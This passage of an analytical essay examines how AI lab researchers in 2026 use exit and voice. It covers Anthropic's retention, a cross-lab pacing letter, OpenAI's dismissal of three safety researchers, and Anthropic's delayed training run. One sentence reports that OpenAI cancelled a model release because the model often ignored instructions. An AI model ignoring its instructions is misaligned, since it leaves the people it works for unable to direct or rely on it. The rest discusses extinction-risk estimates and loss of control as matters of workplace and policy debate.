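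If he's right, this could help explain why so few people leave Anthropic. Staff who lower their opinion of every competitor whenever their own lab disappoints them will never think a rival is enough of an improvement to join. Anthropic's high retention rate would then partly reflect what its staff think of OpenAI, and would be a poor measure of how well Anthropic is keeping its commitments.

However, an incentive to believe something doesn't make it false. Anthropic's competitors may really be less careful, and if so, staying ahead of them could be worth some compromises. Zarkesh accepts that a strong position lets Anthropic influence the industry. He also gives it a lot of credit for bringing in external evaluators, delaying a major training run and moving researchers to safety work. He claims that the bar for decisions like these is very high, and Anthropic's delay shows that it can sometimes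 be met.

### Staff who stayed and objected

In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow the pace of automated AI development. There were about 186 signatories for each of the seven leavers described so far. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because reporters miss most departures and signing a letter is much easier than quitting. But even if 100 people had resigned on principle, there would have been 13 signatories for each of them.

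The people who signed may not have disagreed much with their employers. By September, Amodei was calling for a slowdown himself, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. Unlike the letter OpenAI's staff signed in 2023, this one brought together people from competing companies, which makes sense if they thought no lab could solve the problem alone. For someone with that view, organising with people at a rival lab is more useful than going to work there.

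After Coxon resigned, two team leaders still at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of his warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, wrote that staff there really believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He added that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. But he said the company was "trying its best", and he considered the risk from current models low, according to AFP.

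Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried. He thought companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Zarkesh made a similar argument two months later.

Hubinger and Marks shared much of Coxon's view of the danger but stayed, so a researcher's estimate of the risk is a poor guide to whether they will leave. Hubinger's figure isn't unusual either. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of an extinction-level disaster from losing control of AI at 10%. The three men may have acted differently because of their jobs. Coxon helped make models more capable, so leaving ended his contribution to the danger. If Hubinger or Marks left, Anthropic would have fewer people trying to reduce the danger.

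Their statements were a mild form of voice, since both men described a problem without threatening to do anything about it. Zvi writes that labs discourage current employees from discussing these risks, mainly through cultural pressure but sometimes by withholding permission, and that this is especially common at Anthropic. Both men spoke anyway, but they are senior, and junior colleagues may have felt less free to do so.

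People at OpenAI also spoke up. On 10 September, Mikita Balesni posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. A day later, Tomek Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and very happy to be allowed to say so. Jasmine Wang, replying to Coxon's resignation, warned about the danger of speeding towards recursive self-improvement. OpenAI dismissed all three within about three weeks.

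### The October dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI confirmed the dismissals on 1 October, after The Wall Street Journal reported them. Korbak had worked on safety, and Wang and Balesni on alignment. Like OpenAI's two dismissals in 2024, these shouldn't be counted as resignations.

OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. On 9 October, its research leaders added that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. They said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. The full statement appears in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* (Financial Express).

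The researchers gave a different account in an open letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, without giving more details. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and for Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, during the Hugging Face investigation, so talking to METR was his job. The letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

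OpenAI gave each dismissed researcher a different reason, in three meetings held at the same time. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, thought the reasons were weak and probably a pretext. But he also cites later Wall Street Journal reporting that traces the dismissals to a leak investigation.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can share information with an evaluator because they care about safety and still break a company rule. Outsiders can't judge OpenAI's most serious allegation because the company won't say what the larger breach was. The dismissals came shortly after the researchers' public criticism, but also shortly after their work with outside organisations, so the timing doesn't prove retaliation.

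The dismissals may discourage other staff from objecting, whichever account is right. The three researchers warned that OpenAI's statements about them had already made people less willing to disagree openly. An employee who can't tell exactly what the three did wrong has good reason to be careful about what to tell an evaluator. In Hirschman's terms, voice has become riskier, so silence and exit are both more attractive. OpenAI replied that highly critical debates happen there every day and that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

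### Whether staff pressure changes what labs do

Wiblin thinks staff objections have achieved a lot for the effort people have put into them. He says this is because many people inside the companies want to do the right thing, and because the companies are scared that their staff will come to see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to hire and keep talent. That fear can influence companies even if few people leave, since managers may make concessions if they believe researchers would otherwise follow a mission to a rival.

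Amodei relies on the same fear when he asks new recruits to tell rivals which practice drew them to Anthropic. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but notes that candidates need to fit Anthropic's culture, so they may name a practice because they think they should. The rival would then get a false impression of how much that practice matters in recruiting. The result might still be good, but it would be evidence of what managers believe about researchers rather than what researchers want.

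The fear of losing talent can also make labs less cautious. Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and the best researchers. Karnofsky had made a similar prediction about a lab pausing alone. Wiblin and Rodriguez could both be right, because some researchers want the most responsible lab and others want the most advanced one. Managers will respond to whichever group they are more afraid of losing.

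Anthropic's delayed training run is a useful test of whether staff pressure works. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, mostly from teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others.

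The order of events rules out some explanations. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, supplies several of the dates.

| Date in 2026 | What staff did | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| February to June | | Held back its Mythos model |
| July | More than 1,300 people at several labs signed the pacing letter | |
| 8 September | Coxon resigned | |
| 12 September | | Amodei called for slower progress |
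| 26 October | | Disclosed the delay in its stock-market filing |
| 26 November | Zarkesh published his letter | |
| 30 November | | Amodei announced the delay in an essay |

Zarkesh's letter came four days before Amodei's announcement, but it can't have caused the delay, which Anthropic had disclosed to investors a month earlier. The July letter and Coxon's resignation came early enough to have caused it, but so did the break-ins, which gave Anthropic a reason to slow down even if none of its staff had complained. If the break-ins alarmed both employees and managers, they could have caused both the protests and the delay, even if the protests had no effect on the delay.

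Amodei's explanation doesn't mention staff pressure. He said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic was acting proactively to meet a higher standard. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that two things convinced him to slow down, the first being the drastic speed of AI's progress since about the summer. The essay appeared four days after Coxon resigned, although Amodei had probably been considering such a big change for longer. Even if the resignation did influence him, a chief executive has little reason to credit an employee who has just quit in protest.

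Anthropic had held back Mythos before the July letter. Amodei later said this probably lost it "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Since the company was willing to delay a model before the summer's public protests, it is harder to argue that it needed protests to do so in the autumn.

Tech Trenches doubts that the later delay was much of a sacrifice. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when pretraining starts. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including new models ten days before its shares began trading. But the blog accepts that the schedule probably did change, because a false statement in a stock-market filing carries legal risk.

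The transfers to safety work may matter more to the question of where researchers go. Anthropic moved more than 100 people, about 2% of its workforce. That is over three times as many as it could have added by hiring all of OpenAI's AGI safety staff, which Kokotajlo estimated at roughly 30 in 2024. An internal transfer also lets a worried engineer stop making models more capable without leaving the company. If the people who moved had asked to, that would be good evidence of staff influence, but Anthropic may have assigned them.

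Anthropic's draft federal AI bill is a clearer example of pressure producing a change. The company had quietly circulated a proposal that would have stopped US states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans, report incidents or accept independent evaluations. After fierce criticism online, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part limiting the states, according to Wiblin. The criticism very likely caused this promise, since that part was what people had complained about.

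Anthropic conceded less than Wiblin wanted. It appeared willing to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, but not to let them halt dangerous training. Wiblin urged people inside Anthropic to keep up the pressure. Much of the criticism he describes was public, so the episode is better evidence that outside pressure works than that staff pressure does.

### OpenAI's appeal to safety researchers

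OpenAI took several steps in late 2026 that might have attracted people who care about safety. It paused its biggest training run for a few weeks, cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model often ignored instructions, and promised to bring in outside assessors. It also published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well they predict text. Labs usually keep these figures secret because they show how quickly their underlying models are improving.

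Paul Christiano, OpenAI's former head of alignment research, returned in September to join its non-profit board and serve on the Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion".

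Christiano wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge the company by behaviour they can verify from outside. His decision doesn't show that he thought OpenAI's safety mission had become stronger. Like Scandinaro in February, he may have joined because he thought the company needed help. He also oversees the company as a board member, so his choice is weak evidence of whether a researcher should want to work there.

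No safety researcher has publicly given any of these steps as a reason for joining OpenAI. Scandinaro arrived before them, Lilian Weng returned to the company to work on recursive self-improvement, and Cat Wu joined to manage products. Over the same months, OpenAI lost Heidecke and Robinson and dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang. Less prominent researchers may have joined unnoticed, and recruiting can take months. But a safety researcher considering an offer in October would also have read about the dismissals.

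There is no sign that Zarkesh has joined OpenAI, though he is perhaps the kind of person it would have had the best chance of attracting. He had lost confidence in Anthropic, had come to think better of its competitors, and called OpenAI's disclosure of its perplexity losses "a true olive branch". He also recognised that OpenAI might favour a slowdown based on that measure because such a slowdown would suit OpenAI's competitive position. In his letter, he asks his former colleagues to question their pessimism about other labs, so that the companies can trust each other enough to slow down together.
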